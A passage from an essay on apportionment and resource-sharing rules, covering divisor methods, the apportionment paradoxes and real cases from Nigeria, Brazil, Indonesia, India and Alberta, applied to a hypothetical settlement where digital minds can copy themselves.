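Z's growth lowers the other two quotas. X's quota is three times Y's, so it falls further, and its fractional part drops below Y's. X therefore loses a seat to Y, which has not grown, and Z gains no seats.

Adding a new member can also shift seats between existing members. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, Congress added five seats for it, enlarging the House from 386 to 391. Reapplying Hamilton's method to the larger House would have taken a seat from New York, which had 38, and given it to Maine, which had three, even though neither state's population had changed relative to the other's (Tufts University, 2018). In a settlement, the arrival of community D could likewise move a seat from A to B, even if D brought enough new seats for itself.

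### Dividing by a common number

Divisor methods avoid all three paradoxes. The enforcer picks a number of members per seat, divides each community's population by it and rounds the results. If they add up to too many seats, the enforcer raises the divisor and tries again; if there are too few, it lowers the divisor. The main methods differ only in how they round:

- Jefferson's method rounds every result down.
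- Adams's method rounds every result up.
- Webster's method rounds to the nearest whole number.
- The Huntington–Hill method rounds up if the result is above the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers. Between 1 and 2 this threshold is √(1 × 2), or 1.41, and between 5 and 6 it is √(5 × 6), or 5.48.

*The Theory of Apportionment* (Balinski and Young, 1980) contains an example with six states and 36 seats in which each of these methods gives a different result.

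| Members | Quota | Largest remainder | Jefferson | Webster | Huntington–Hill | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27,744 | 9.99 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25,178 | 9.06 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 19,951 | 7.18 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 14,610 | 5.26 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 9,225 | 3.32 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3,292 | 1.19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Jefferson's method needs a divisor of about 2,520 here. The largest state then has a quotient of 11.01, which rounds down to 11 seats, and the next largest has 9.99, which rounds down to nine. Adams's method needs a divisor of about 3,080, which gives the smallest state a quotient of 1.07, rounded up to two seats.

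These methods avoid the paradoxes because they use the same divisor for every community. When the council grows, the divisor falls, so no community's result gets smaller. When X grows by a larger percentage than Y, X can lose a seat only if the divisor has risen by a larger percentage than X. Y's result has then fallen too, so Y cannot gain a seat. When a new community joins, the enforcer can keep the old divisor and add as many seats as the newcomer's rounded result, without changing any other community's seats.

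Balinski and Young also prove that among methods that meet some basic requirements, such as treating states of equal population alike, only divisor methods avoid the population paradox.

The rounding rule affects which states benefit. Balinski and Young applied the methods to the populations in nineteen US censuses and compared states in pairs. The smaller state came out ahead in 25 per cent of pairs under Jefferson's method, 51 per cent under Webster's, 54 per cent under Huntington–Hill and 77 per cent under Adams's. Congress dropped Jefferson's method in 1840 because of its evident bias, according to Brookings' *Dividing the House*. It has used Huntington–Hill since 1941, although Balinski and Young think Webster's method is fairer.

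### Balinski and Young's theorem

A method stays within quota if it always gives every state its quota rounded down or up. Jefferson's method does not, because in the table above it gives eleven seats to a state whose quota is 9.99. The largest-remainder method always stays within quota, but it is subject to the paradoxes.

Balinski and Young prove that if there are at least four states, and at least three more seats than states, any method that meets their basic requirements and always stays within quota will sometimes produce the population paradox. They define this paradox as a state losing a seat to another even though its own population has grown by at least as large a percentage. With three states, Webster's method avoids the paradox and always stays within quota.

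The Alabama paradox, in which a state loses a seat because the House grows, is easier to avoid than the population paradox. *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (2024) notes that a method can avoid it and still stay within quota. Balinski and Young designed such a method in 1975 but later advised against it because it allows the population paradox.

Gölz and colleagues showed that the conflict does not depend on Balinski and Young's basic requirements. Their example divides ten council seats among one community of 824 members and four communities of 44 members each. The large community's quota is 8.24, so it must get eight or nine seats.

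If the large community gets nine seats, one small community gets the remaining seat and the other three get none. If the small community with the seat then grows to 222 members, the large community's quota falls to 6.99, so it gets at most seven seats. The enlarged community's quota is 1.88, so it gets at most two. This leaves at least one seat for the three communities that had none. The large community has lost seats and one of those three has gained, although neither has changed in size.

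If the large community gets eight seats instead, two small communities have one each. If the other two small communities then shrink to a single member each, the large community's quota rises to 9.02. It therefore gets at least nine seats, which leaves at most one for the two that had one each. One of them loses a seat while the large community gains, though again neither has changed in size. So the paradox occurs whichever way the method rounds.

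*Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment* (Varshney, 2026) extends the result to four communities. Varshney prepared the preprint's proofs with the help of ChatGPT. They compare councils of three, five, eight and ten seats. It therefore remains open whether four communities face the same conflict when the number of seats is fixed and Balinski and Young's basic requirements are not assumed.

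A settlement would probably do better to give up the quota than to accept the population paradox. Balinski and Young found that Webster's method is very unlikely to violate the quota in practice. They also argue that when a large state is one seat short, restoring that seat can take a far larger share of a small state's representation than the large state had lost. The population paradox is a bigger worry in a settlement than in the United States, because the gaps between communities' growth rates could be much wider. Avoiding it also makes counting easier. Gölz and colleagues point out that under a method with the paradox, a state might do better by understating its population. Without the paradox, a community has no reason to hide members, so the enforcer only has to look for false or newly made ones.

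Newly made members could still change an allocation near a rounding threshold. After the 2020 census, New York lost a seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents. A community of digital minds in the same position could keep its seat by making 89 copies shortly before the count.

A lottery would remove most of this temptation. Grimmett's *Stochastic apportionment* proposes one that is easy to carry out. The enforcer puts the communities in random order and lays their quotas end to end along a line, starting from a random point between 0 and 1. Each community gets one seat for every whole number in its stretch of the line. It always receives its quota rounded up or down, and on average it receives exactly its quota. New York's 89 extra residents would have raised its expected number of seats by about 0.0001.

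A lottery would also help very small groups. In a council of 100 seats for 10,000 people, the monastery of 40 has a quota of 0.4 seats. Webster's method would usually give it no seat in any term, whereas the lottery would give it a seat in two terms out of five on average. Gölz and colleagues devised a lottery that also avoids the Alabama paradox. No lottery can both stay within quota and be sure to avoid the population paradox, because it would have to draw a rule that does both, and no such rule exists.

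### Rounding down rewards mergers, rounding up rewards splits

Suppose two groups have enough members for 2.6 and 1.6 seats. If the enforcer rounds down, they get two seats and one seat separately, but if they merged they would have enough members for 4.2 seats and get four. If the enforcer rounds up, groups with enough members for 2.3 and 1.3 seats do better apart. They get three seats and two separately, but merged they would have enough members for 3.6 and get only four.

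The divisor may have to change after a merger or a split, but this does not reverse the result. Under Jefferson's method, two groups that merge initially have either the same number of seats as before or one more. If they have one more, the council is one seat too large, so the divisor must rise until some group loses a seat. Even if the merged group loses it, that group still has as many seats as the two had before. The same argument shows that a group never loses seats by splitting in two under Adams's method. Balinski and Young prove that, among methods that satisfy two mild conditions, Jefferson's is the only one under which groups never lose seats by merging, and Adams's is the only one under which they never lose seats by splitting. One of these conditions is that two groups always divide the same combined number of seats in the same way, whichever other groups are present.

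Under all the main divisor methods, a single merger or split in two shifts at most one seat, but a group that splits many times can gain or lose much more. Suppose A and B have 100 members each, C has 400 and the council has 60 seats. The quotas are exactly 10, 10 and 40, so every method gives C 40 seats if it stays whole. If C splits into fifty communities of eight members, each has a quota of 0.8, and their combined number of seats depends on the method.

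| Method | Seats for A and B | Total for C's fifty parts |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 12 each | 36 |
| Largest remainder | 10 each | 40 |
| Webster | 6 each | 48 |
| Huntington–Hill | 5 each | 50 |
| Adams | 5 each | 50 |

In the table, the enforcer draws lots among the fifty parts when there are too few seats for all of them. The Huntington–Hill and Adams methods give every community a seat, however small it is. Webster's method is nearly unbiased when states haven't chosen their sizes to gain seats, but a community could exploit it by splitting into parts just large enough to round up to one seat each.

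Jefferson's method protects best against sham splits, but it also penalizes communities that have always been small, such as the monastery. None of these methods addresses copying, since they all allocate by headcount.

### Which things come in whole pieces?

Energy and money come in units so small that rounding is negligible. Each community can therefore have its exact proportional share, and the paradoxes disappear.

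A council can avoid rounding seats to whole numbers by letting each community send one delegate whose vote has a fractional weight, such as 4.29. Offices that only one person can hold are harder to divide, though communities can take turns holding them or draw lots with chances proportional to their quotas.

For star systems, the effect of rounding depends on how many are being divided. If a thousand communities divide a hundred billion stars, the average quota is a hundred million, and an error of one star hardly matters. If they divide only the few dozen systems nearest to the Earth, most communities have quotas well below one, so some will get a whole system and others none. A community with a quota of 0.4 systems that gets none could accept payment worth 0.4 of one. But if the enforcer recalculates the division after every census, the paradoxes become serious, because losing a star system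 it has settled would be much worse for a community than losing a seat.

### When a newcomer arrives and the supply is fixed

Consistency is also a problem for things that can be divided finely, if people want them in different combinations. Economists use two tests. Population monotonicity requires that nobody already present gains when a newcomer arrives and the resources do not increase. Resource monotonicity requires that nobody loses when the same people have more to share. In work on apportionment, "population monotonicity" instead means avoiding the population paradox.

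Dividing one good equally by headcount passes both tests, because newcomers reduce everyone's share and extra units increase it. With several goods, reasonable rules can fail. *Monotonicity and competitive equilibrium in cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2018) shows that common rules also fail when people value parts of the same good differently, as they often do with land.

For example, suppose a settlement divides 12 units of energy and 12 of land equally among its communities and lets them trade. A digital community wants only energy, and a farming community needs one unit of energy for each unit of land. Each gets six units of each good, and nobody wants the digital community's land. When a community of herders who want only land joins, each community's share falls to four units of each good. The digital community swaps its land for the herders' energy and ends up with eight units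 of energy, two more than before. The farmers gain nothing from trading, so the herders' arrival leaves them worse off, with four units of each good instead of six.

This arrangement also fails the other test. If land doubles to 24 units, its price falls. The digital community sells land to buy part of its energy, so it ends up with about 6.9 units of energy instead of eight.

Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, looked for a rule that would always pass the test for newcomers. Thomson's version is that if supporting another person requires sacrifices, "everybody should contribute". He combined this with four standard conditions:

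- No other division would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.
- The result does not depend on the scale used to measure each person's satisfaction.
- Small changes in the problem do not cause jumps in the result.
- People's names do not matter.

Only one rule meets all five conditions. It extends a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed for two people. The enforcer works out the most satisfaction each person could get if they received everything. It then gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum, and makes this fraction as large as possible.

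In the example, each community's maximum would be 12 if it could use everything, because even the farmers could use 12 units of both goods.

| Rule | Digital community (energy) | Farmers (of each good) | Herders (land) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the herders arrive, all rules | 6 | 6 | – |
| Equal shares, then trade | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6 | 6 | 6 |

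Thomson's rule gives the herders the six unused units of land, and nobody else loses anything. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same result as trade and fails the test.

It is less clear that Thomson's condition suits a community that makes its own newcomers. If there is one good and everyone values each unit equally, his rule gives every claimant an equal share. This is the per-head rule when the claimants are individuals, so A and B contribute to the share of every child or copy in C. If the claimants are communities, it becomes the per-community rule, and a community can get a larger combined share by splitting.

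Inherited shares pass the weaker test, since nobody already present gains when C grows. But only the newcomers' parents or originals give anything up, so not everyone contributes. A person's share also depends on descent, which conflicts with the condition that names do not matter. Requiring everyone to contribute seems fair when nobody chose the newcomer's arrival, as when a shipwrecked sailor washes ashore. It is harder to defend when one community decides to add members and the others have no say.

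### Between counting heads and counting communities

Some institutions use degressive proportionality, which gives larger groups more, but less than in proportion to their size. The best-known example is the European Parliament. Balinski and Young list the seats that nine countries negotiated in 1976. West Germany had 62 million people and received 81 seats, while Luxembourg had 357,000 people and received six. Each West German seat represented about 766,000 people, compared with fewer than 60,000 for each Luxembourg seat. In strict proportion, West Germany would have had 98 of the 410 seats and Luxembourg one at most.

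The negotiators had also agreed that no country would have fewer seats than in the previous parliament, so small countries were favoured partly because of the seats they already held. The European Union's treaty now requires degressive proportionality, with between six and 96 seats for each country. In 2011 a group of mathematicians proposed a simple formula that would give every country five seats, plus more in proportion to population, up to the maximum of 96.

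Under such rules a community still gains by growing, but less than under the per-head rule, and it also gains by splitting. In 1976 Belgium had 9.8 million people and 24 seats. At that rate, six countries of Belgium's size would have had 144 seats, while West Germany, with more people than all six combined, had 81.

In 1946 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose gave a mathematical reason for a compromise in which a delegate's voting power is proportional to the square root of the population represented. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome, whatever the size of their country. A citizen's vote matters only if it decides the result at home and the delegate's vote then decides the result in the council.

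If n other voters in a community each vote yes or no as if by tossing a coin, the probability that they tie, so that one more vote decides, is about √(2/(πn)). This is 8 per cent when n is 100 and 4 per cent when n is 400. Members of the larger community are half as likely to decide what their delegate does, so the delegate needs twice the power to give them the same influence as members of the smaller one, even though their community has about four times as many voters.

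But a community's power may not be proportional to its number of votes. If A, B and C have 100, 100 and 400 members, Penrose's rule gives them 10, 10 and 20 votes. When a decision needs more than half of the 40 votes, C's vote is decisive in three of the four ways A and B can vote, while A's is decisive in only one of the four ways B and C can vote. C therefore has three times A's power with only twice its votes. The mismatch is usually much smaller with many communities, and choosing the right majority threshold reduces it further.

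The more serious weakness is the assumption that people vote independently. Members of a close-knit community tend to agree, and exact copies always do. In a community of 400 copies of one person, the vote is never close, so no single member decides anything, however much power the delegate has. The square root then loses its justification, although it still slows the rise in C's influence as C grows.

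A settlement could also allocate votes by population in one chamber and equally among communities in another, as the United States does, and require every law to pass both. With 400 of the 600 members, C would control the first chamber, but A and B could outvote it two to one in the second. C could not abolish the inherited share without winning over A or B, however many copies it made. However, either side could block any change, including one that most people needed.

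If C split into four, it would have four of the six votes in the second chamber and control both chambers. The US Constitution guards against this by requiring both Congress and the existing state's legislature to approve any new state formed inside it. If the settlement similarly required both chambers to approve every split, C would need the support of A or B to divide.

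## What has happened where money, seats or land were shared among growing groups?

Nigeria's military governments could create states by decree, without the consent of the existing ones. The number of states rose from 12 in 1967 to 19 in 1976, 21 in 1987, 30 in 1991 and 36 in 1996. Each new state received a share of federal revenue, which soon came mostly from oil, because the government divided part of it equally among the states regardless of population. In 1970 it divided half of the states' common pool equally, and since the early 1980s it has divided 40 per cent that way. Much of the rest depends on population.

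A region could therefore raise its share of the equal part by splitting more often than the others. The table tracks four of the 12 original states and leaves out small boundary changes.

| State in 1967 | States in the same area by 1996 | Share of the equal part with 12 states | Share with 36 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 5 | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| East-Central | 5 | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Kano | 2 | 8.3% | 5.6% |
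| Lagos | 1 | 8.3% | 2.8% |

Lagos grew into one of the largest cities in Africa but remained a single state while the number of Nigerian states tripled, so its share of the money divided equally among states fell by two-thirds.

Suberu (2001), in *Federalism and Ethnic Conflict in Nigeria*, argues that competition for federal money drove much of the demand for new states. The history is consistent with this, but nobody has measured the effect, which would be hard to do because the same formula applied to the whole country at once. In 1967 the military government broke up four large regions into 12 states, mainly to weaken the Eastern Region, which was about to secede. The government adopted the rule dividing half the money equally among states three years later, so the money cannot explain this first step. Ethnic minorities had also wanted states of their own since before independence.

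Nigeria has created no new states since 1996, although a national conference in 2014 recommended 18 more. Under the 1999 constitution, a new state requires a referendum in the area concerned, the approval of a majority of the states and a two-thirds vote in both houses of the federal legislature. Each existing state would lose money to a new one, so the states have a reason to refuse. As a result, the division into states has not changed since the military left power. The south-east has five states, while the other five zones each have six or seven. South-eastern leaders have campaigned for a sixth state without success.

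Because part of the pool was divided by population, Nigeria's regions accused one another of inflating their numbers. Governments threw out the censuses of 1962 and 1973, so the 1963 figures stayed in use until 1991. That year's census found about 88 million people, when many estimates had been well over 100 million. Inflated counts would be harder to prevent with digital minds, since a community could start real ones for census day and stop them afterwards.

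### Small municipalities in Brazil

Brazil's federal government shares tax revenue with municipalities through a fund that pays by population bracket. Outside the state capitals, every municipality with up to 10,188 residents gets a weight of 0.6, and the weight rises in steps to 4.0 for those with more than 156,216. A town of 5,000 therefore receives as much as a town of 10,000 in the same state. If a municipality of 20,000 people splits into four equal parts, the total weight doubles from 1.2 to 2.4.

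Brazil's 1988 constitution let state legislatures approve new municipalities after a vote in the area that wanted to leave. The number of municipalities rose from 4,491 at the 1991 census to 5,507 at the 2000 census.

The same federal transfer made splitting municipalities attractive in every state, but it was not enough by itself to cause splits. Between the two censuses, Rio Grande do Sul went from 333 municipalities to 467, while Bahia stayed at 415. Tomio (2002), in *A criação de municípios após a Constituição de 1988*, compared the states and attributed the differences largely to their own rules on new municipalities and to bargaining in their legislatures.

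A constitutional amendment in 1996 required the whole municipality to vote on a split, including the part that would stay behind. It also required a federal law before new municipalities could be created. Congress passed two such laws, in 2013 and 2014, but President Dilma Rousseff vetoed both, partly because of the cost. Very few municipalities have appeared since the amendment, although the fund still favours small ones. Because splitting fell sharply while the financial reward hardly changed, this is fairly good evidence that a consent rule can stop splitting even when splitting pays, though comparing the years before and after a change in the law can mislead.

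Since about 1990, Brazil has also given each state a fixed percentage of the fund, so a new municipality takes money only from others in its own state. The states therefore have inherited shares, but a different rule divides the money within each state. The fixed percentages protected Bahia's municipalities from the splits in Rio Grande do Sul. In the three-community example, a fixed share for each original community would protect A and B however many parts C split into.

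The brackets also created an incentive to inflate population figures. Litschig (2012), in *Are Rules-Based Government Programs Shielded from Special-Interest Politics?*, found that suspiciously many municipalities were just above a threshold in the official population estimates for 1991, apparently because someone had adjusted the estimates.

### Indonesian districts

Indonesia had 292 districts in 1998, when President Suharto fell, 434 by 2004 and more than 500 by 2014. From 2001, decentralisation made districts responsible for most public services and gave them a large general grant. For several years the grant formula included an equal amount for every district and took account of civil servants' salary costs. Leaders of new districts gained a budget, a council and many government jobs.

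Fitrani, Hofman and Kaiser (2005), in *Unity in Diversity?*, compared districts that had split with districts that had not. Splits were more likely where people were spread over a large area and where there was more ethnic and political diversity. Natural resources and greater scope for officials to profit from a larger bureaucracy also made splits more likely. Money therefore appears to have been one motive among several, and some of the others were reasonable. For example, people on a remote island may want a government office they can reach in a day.

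In *Splitting the Difference?* (2016), Pierskalla put more weight on ethnic geography. He argued that earlier work had focused on what national politicians gained from new districts and neglected local demand. Using his own data on Indonesian splits, he found that how ethnic groups were distributed within a district helped predict whether it would split, even after he controlled for other explanations.

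Both studies show which districts were more likely to split, but not how many splits would have happened without the grant. All districts faced the same national formula, so no group went without the reward. The results are compatible with either a large or a modest effect of money.

Bazzi and Gudgeon (2021), in *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions*, studied how conflict changed after the splits. They could compare places that divided at different dates because the government had suspended the creation of districts for several years at a time, which delayed some splits for reasons unconnected with local violence. Splitting reduced violence when it gave groups separate governments. The benefit disappeared, or even reversed, when the new borders left a district polarized between large rival groups, and the harm was greatest around elections in which the winner took control of the new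 local government.

This is the strongest causal evidence from the three countries, but it concerns the effects of splitting, not its causes. It also gives an enforcer a reason to allow some splits that cost other communities money. The Indonesian government has mostly refused new districts since 2014, which prevents splits that would reduce conflict as well as those made to get the grant.

Digital communities would have the same reason to split as these states and districts, because equal payments to each community reward splitting whoever the members are. They might split faster, since a group of digital minds could copy its administrators along with everyone else, while a new Nigerian state needs territory, ministries and a capital that take officials years to set up. Neither Nigeria nor Brazil had an inherited share that passed from a parent to its successors at every level, so we can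 learn little from them about how well one would work.

### India's frozen seats

India's constitution gives states seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to their populations, and the seats are meant to be redistributed after every census. Once governments were urging people to have smaller families, this rule meant that states that slowed their population growth would lose seats to states that didn't. In 1976 a constitutional amendment froze each state's number of seats based on the 1971 census. The freeze was to last until the first census after 2000, but in 2001 another amendment extended it to the first census after 2026. According to Surya and Sriram (2026) in *Issues for Consideration*, the official purpose of the extension was to motivate state governments to stabilize their populations.

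*Delimitation After Defeat* (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, 2026) reports that Bihar's population has grown by about 215 per cent since 1971 and Kerala's by 70 per cent. That is about 2.1 per cent a year in Bihar and 1 per cent in Kerala. The table uses Surya and Sriram's figures for the 2011 census, and its last column shows each state's present number of seats increased by half.

| State | People per seat in 2011 | Seats now | Seats in proportion to the 2011 census, same total | Present seats plus 50 per cent |
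|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 1.7 million | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Tamil Nadu | 1.8 million | 39 | 32 | 58.5 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2.5 million | 80 | 89 | 120 |
| Bihar | 2.6 million | 40 | 46 | 60 |

A vote in Kerala therefore counted for about one and a half times as much as a vote in Bihar. The longer the freeze lasts, the more disruptive a return to the constitutional rule becomes. Tillin and colleagues report that reallocating the same number of seats by population would have moved 19 seats between states on the 2001 census and about 26 on the 2011 census. On the population projections for 2026, it would move 36.

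The freeze probably did not motivate anyone to slow population growth. It applied to both Bihar and Kerala, so it cannot explain why their growth differed, and Kerala's birth rate was already falling before 1976. States kept their seats whether or not they slowed their growth, so the freeze removed a penalty for having fewer children without adding a reward. Removing the penalty still mattered to southern politicians, who would have struggled to defend family planning if it reduced their states' power in parliament.

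### A freeze extended to 2051

The freeze was due to end with a census whose reference date is March 2027. In March 2025 the chief ministers of Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Telangana and Punjab met in Chennai with other politicians and demanded a 25-year extension, as Mohan (2025) reports in *Southern states reject population formula, seek GDP-based representation*. Telangana's chief minister also asked for the five southern states to have 33 per cent of the seats instead of 24, to match their contribution to the economy. The chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, who did not attend, had recently urged young couples to have more children. He was worried about the state's falling birth rate as well as its influence, so his appeal is only weak evidence that the expected population formula changed policy.

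In April 2026 India's national government introduced a constitutional amendment that would have let parliament choose which census to use. A companion bill specified the 2011 census. The package would also have raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850 and reserved a third of its seats for women. Parliament had already passed that reservation in 2023 but tied it to a later census.

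Ministers promised that southern states would not lose out, but Tillin and colleagues note that the bills contained no such guarantee. The promise was also easy to misunderstand, because a state could gain seats in a larger house while its share fell. Surya and Sriram calculate that if the house grew by half and followed the 2011 census, Kerala would go from 20 seats to 22, but its share would fall from 3.7 to 2.7 per cent. Southern parties cared about the share. According to NDTV Profit's *850-Seat Parliament A Step Closer As Delimitation Bill Crosses Lok Sabha Hurdle* (2026), the amendment received 298 votes to 230 on 17 April. This was well short of the two-thirds it needed.

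The government tried again in November. Its new amendment gives every state 50 per cent more seats and freezes the states' shares until 2051. A commission will redraw constituencies within each state using the latest published census, according to Hindustan Times' *New quota bill proposes 50 per cent increase in seats* (2026). Votes will therefore carry roughly equal weight within each state, but not across states.

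This time the DMK, Tamil Nadu's largest party in the Lok Sabha, supported the change. Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) attributes this to written commitments that preserved the state's 7.18 per cent of seats and the 1971 base. The Lok Sabha passed the amendment on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, ten more than required (Mohan, *Govt's push for a new electoral map passes Lok Sabha test*). The DMK's support was probably decisive, since it had 22 members in the house, according to Onmanorama's *Delimitation Bill* (2026). The Rajya Sabha passed it on 3 December by 177 votes to 65.

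The amendment was not yet law the next day. The New Indian Express's *Rajya Sabha Secretariat asks state legislatures to ratify women's reservation bill* (2026) reports that at least half of the state legislatures had to ratify it before the president could approve it.

If the states ratify the latest amendment, India will have postponed the return to population-based seats three times. The first freeze began during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government had suspended democracy, but elected parliaments extended it. Those who benefit from a temporary freeze have more to lose each time it is due to expire. In a house where constitutional changes need a two-thirds vote, they can often bargain for an extension even if most people live elsewhere.

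Party interests also softened the conflict between states. The governing BJP is strong in the north, which would have gained seats, yet it proposed to leave each state's share of seats unchanged because it wanted the women's quota and needed southern votes. Communities in a settlement might have fewer political ties across borders, which would give a faster-growing community less reason to accept a frozen share.

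Parliament could also ease the dispute by adding seats. A settlement could likewise enlarge its council, but it could not enlarge a fixed supply of land or energy. Adding seats still involved rounding. Half of Tamil Nadu's 39 seats is 19.5, so the state cannot receive exactly the number the formula gives.

The speed of copying is a bigger difference. Bihar's population has roughly tripled in the 55 years since the 1971 census. A digital community that doubled every year would triple in 19 months. If it had enough hardware to keep doubling, it would have more than 33 million members for every original one by the end of a 25-year freeze. India's experience suggests that people will tolerate votes of unequal weight for decades when the difference is less than twofold, but it provides no evidence about a difference of millions to one.

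### Rewarding states for slower growth

The same dispute arises over money. Every five years a Finance Commission recommends how to divide the central government's shared taxes among the states. For decades the commissions used population figures from 1971, so that states with slower population growth would not lose revenue. The fourteenth commission gave some weight to the 2011 census, and the government told the fifteenth to use 2011 figures. The India Forum's *Continuity and Change in the 16th Finance Commission* records that some states complained to the president about the instructions given to the fifteenth commission.

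The Fifteenth Finance Commission compensated by adding a demographic performance criterion, which gives more to states that limited their population growth. *Report of the 16th Finance Commission for 2026-31* (Singh, 2026) compares the weights used by the fifteenth and sixteenth commissions.

| Criterion | 2021–26 | 2026–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income per person | 45% | 42.5% |
| Population in 2011 | 15% | 17.5% |
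| Land area | 15% | 10% |
| Demographic performance | 12.5% | 10% |
| Forest | 10% | 10% |
| Tax and fiscal effort | 2.5% | – |
| Contribution to national output | – | 10% |

These criteria partly work against one another. The population criterion favours populous states, while the demographic performance criterion favours states that grew slowly. The criterion with the most weight favours states with low income per person, so if rapid population growth keeps a state poor, the state can recover there what it loses on demographic performance. A tax that equalized incomes in the three-community example had a similar effect, because community C became poor as its population grew.

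The five southern states together received 18 per cent of the shared taxes under the fourteenth commission, 15.8 per cent under the fifteenth and 17 per cent under the sixteenth. Their share fell when the reward for slow growth first appeared and rose when its weight was cut, so the other criteria must have mattered more. The new weight for contribution to national output probably helped the south, which is richer than the north.

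The fifteenth commission based the reward on fertility rates, but the sixteenth bases it on population growth between 1971 and 2011, which no state can now change. The criterion compensates states for what they did in the past, and it can influence births today only if people expect a future commission to use later dates.

This is a reason for a settlement to decide early whether such a payment is meant as compensation or as an incentive. Compensation can use an old count that nobody can manipulate, but an incentive needs up-to-date counts, and a community could earn it by hiding members or moving them elsewhere before the census. An incentive would also have to be large. India's payment, at 10 per cent of the pool, is small compared with what a community could gain if each new copy brought in more than its upkeep.

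### Land for Hutterite colonies in Alberta

Alberta, in western Canada, tried to restrict the land available to the Hutterites, a fast-growing group who live in farming colonies that own everything in common. Eaton and Mayer (1953), in *The Social Biology of Very High Fertility Among the Hutterites*, traced their growth in North America from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely through births. That is about 4.3 per cent a year, or a doubling every sixteen or seventeen years.

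A colony prepares to divide when it has about 130 to 150 members and no longer has enough responsible work for its young adults. It saves for years to buy land and equip a second farm. The members then form two groups with a similar mix of ages, and in many colonies they draw lots to decide which group will move. Each half starts with fewer than a hundred people and repeats the process about a generation later.

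The Hutterites came to Alberta from the United States in 1918, after Americans persecuted them for refusing military service. Many of their new neighbours also disliked their pacifism, and farmers feared that colonies would buy up whole districts, outbid young families, and leave village shops without customers and schools without pupils. In 1942 the province banned land sales to Hutterites and enemy aliens. The Communal Property Act of 1947 replaced the ban with limits on new colonies, which could have no more than 6,400 acres and had to be at least 40 miles from any other colony.

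The minimum distance between colonies was far more restrictive than the acreage limit. A colony of 6,400 acres covers ten square miles. Even if colonies are packed as tightly as possible while staying 40 miles apart, there is only one for about every 1,390 square miles, so together they own about 0.7 per cent of the land.

Alberta's Hutterite colonies went on dividing, but many of the new ones settled outside the province, in Montana and, from 1952, in Saskatchewan. *Limits on Liberty* (Janzen 1990) describes this movement and how Saskatchewan's government tried to spread the newcomers out by negotiation. Alberta dropped the 40-mile rule in 1960, but a colony then needed permission from a provincial board and the cabinet to buy land. Hutterites challenged the law in court and lost in 1969, when the Supreme Court of Canada held that it regulated land ownership, a provincial matter, rather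 than religion.

The law certainly changed where colonies settled, but it is much less likely to have changed how many children they had. *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (Laing, 1980) found that births among Alberta's Hutterites declined between 1951 and 1971, while the law was in force. But fertility kept falling after the province removed the restrictions, partly because people married later. Without a comparison group, this history cannot rule out a small effect of land shortages on births, but it gives little support to a large one.

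A new provincial government under Peter Lougheed passed a bill of rights in 1972 and decided that a law aimed at one religious group was incompatible with it. The law's repeal took effect in 1973. Alberta now has more than 150 colonies. Farmers still sometimes complain when a colony buys land nearby, but they have not disappeared from the countryside, as some of the law's supporters feared.

Alberta's farmers were hostile to the colonies even though the colonies paid the market price for their land and took no share of a common fund from them. A settlement with inherited shares could face the same resentment if C earned enough to buy land in A and B, even if every sale was voluntary. The settlement might have good reason to limit such purchases, because they compensate the sellers but not the sellers' neighbours. But Alberta protected those neighbours by treating one group's way of life as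 the problem, and the law eventually lost its support as a result.

Land would also be a weaker limit on digital minds than on farmers. Hutterites need a certain area to feed a family or grow enough to sell, although many colonies have increased their income per acre by raising pigs and poultry. A digital community could fit many more members onto the same site whenever hardware improved. To restrain its growth, the enforcer would have to limit its energy or computing power.

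The people whom Alberta's law kept out could move to Saskatchewan or Montana, so Alberta never had to find room for them all. If a settlement covered all the territory anyone could reach, a community that was refused more land would have to live more densely, have fewer new members or persuade another community to take some of them in.

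## Can shares be settled once, on a fixed date?

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a kind of inherited share in the whole universe in the notes to his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In the book, he predicts replicators, machines that build copies of themselves from raw materials. Settlers with replicators could use the resources of space very quickly, so Drexler asked who should own those resources.

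He rejected homesteading, under which the first person to use an asteroid owns it, because somebody could release a replicator and claim every unclaimed object as fast as the machines could reach it. He also rejected dividing space equally and then redividing it to keep the shares equal, because even if 99 per cent of people limited their families, the growth of the other 1 per cent would reduce everyone to the Malthusian limit. He made this argument against the per-head rule eight years before Hanson's article on uploads.

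Drexler's own plan was to divide space equally among all people, but only once. Each person would get "genuine, permanent, transferable ownership" and would provide for any descendants from that share. Groups could then pursue different futures, and the frugal would stay rich. The plan relied on what he called active shields to protect owners from attack and theft, so it too would need an enforcer.

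A one-time division of shares also needs a date. Drexler borrowed the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point: people who want to agree on something, but don't much mind what, tend to settle on whichever option stands out. He suggested 12 April 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight and thirty after the first space shuttle's, and called it Inheritance Day.

An announced date gives people a reason to multiply before it arrives. Drexler proposed that if anyone found and used a way to raise human reproduction rates tenfold or more, Inheritance Day should immediately move back to 12 April of the preceding year. That is between eight and 21 months earlier, which is ample time to exclude the extra births but not the extra copies. If a community had doubled every month for two years before anyone noticed, it would still have had at least eight members for each original one on the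 earlier date. If copying is expected, it would be better to choose a date before copying was possible.

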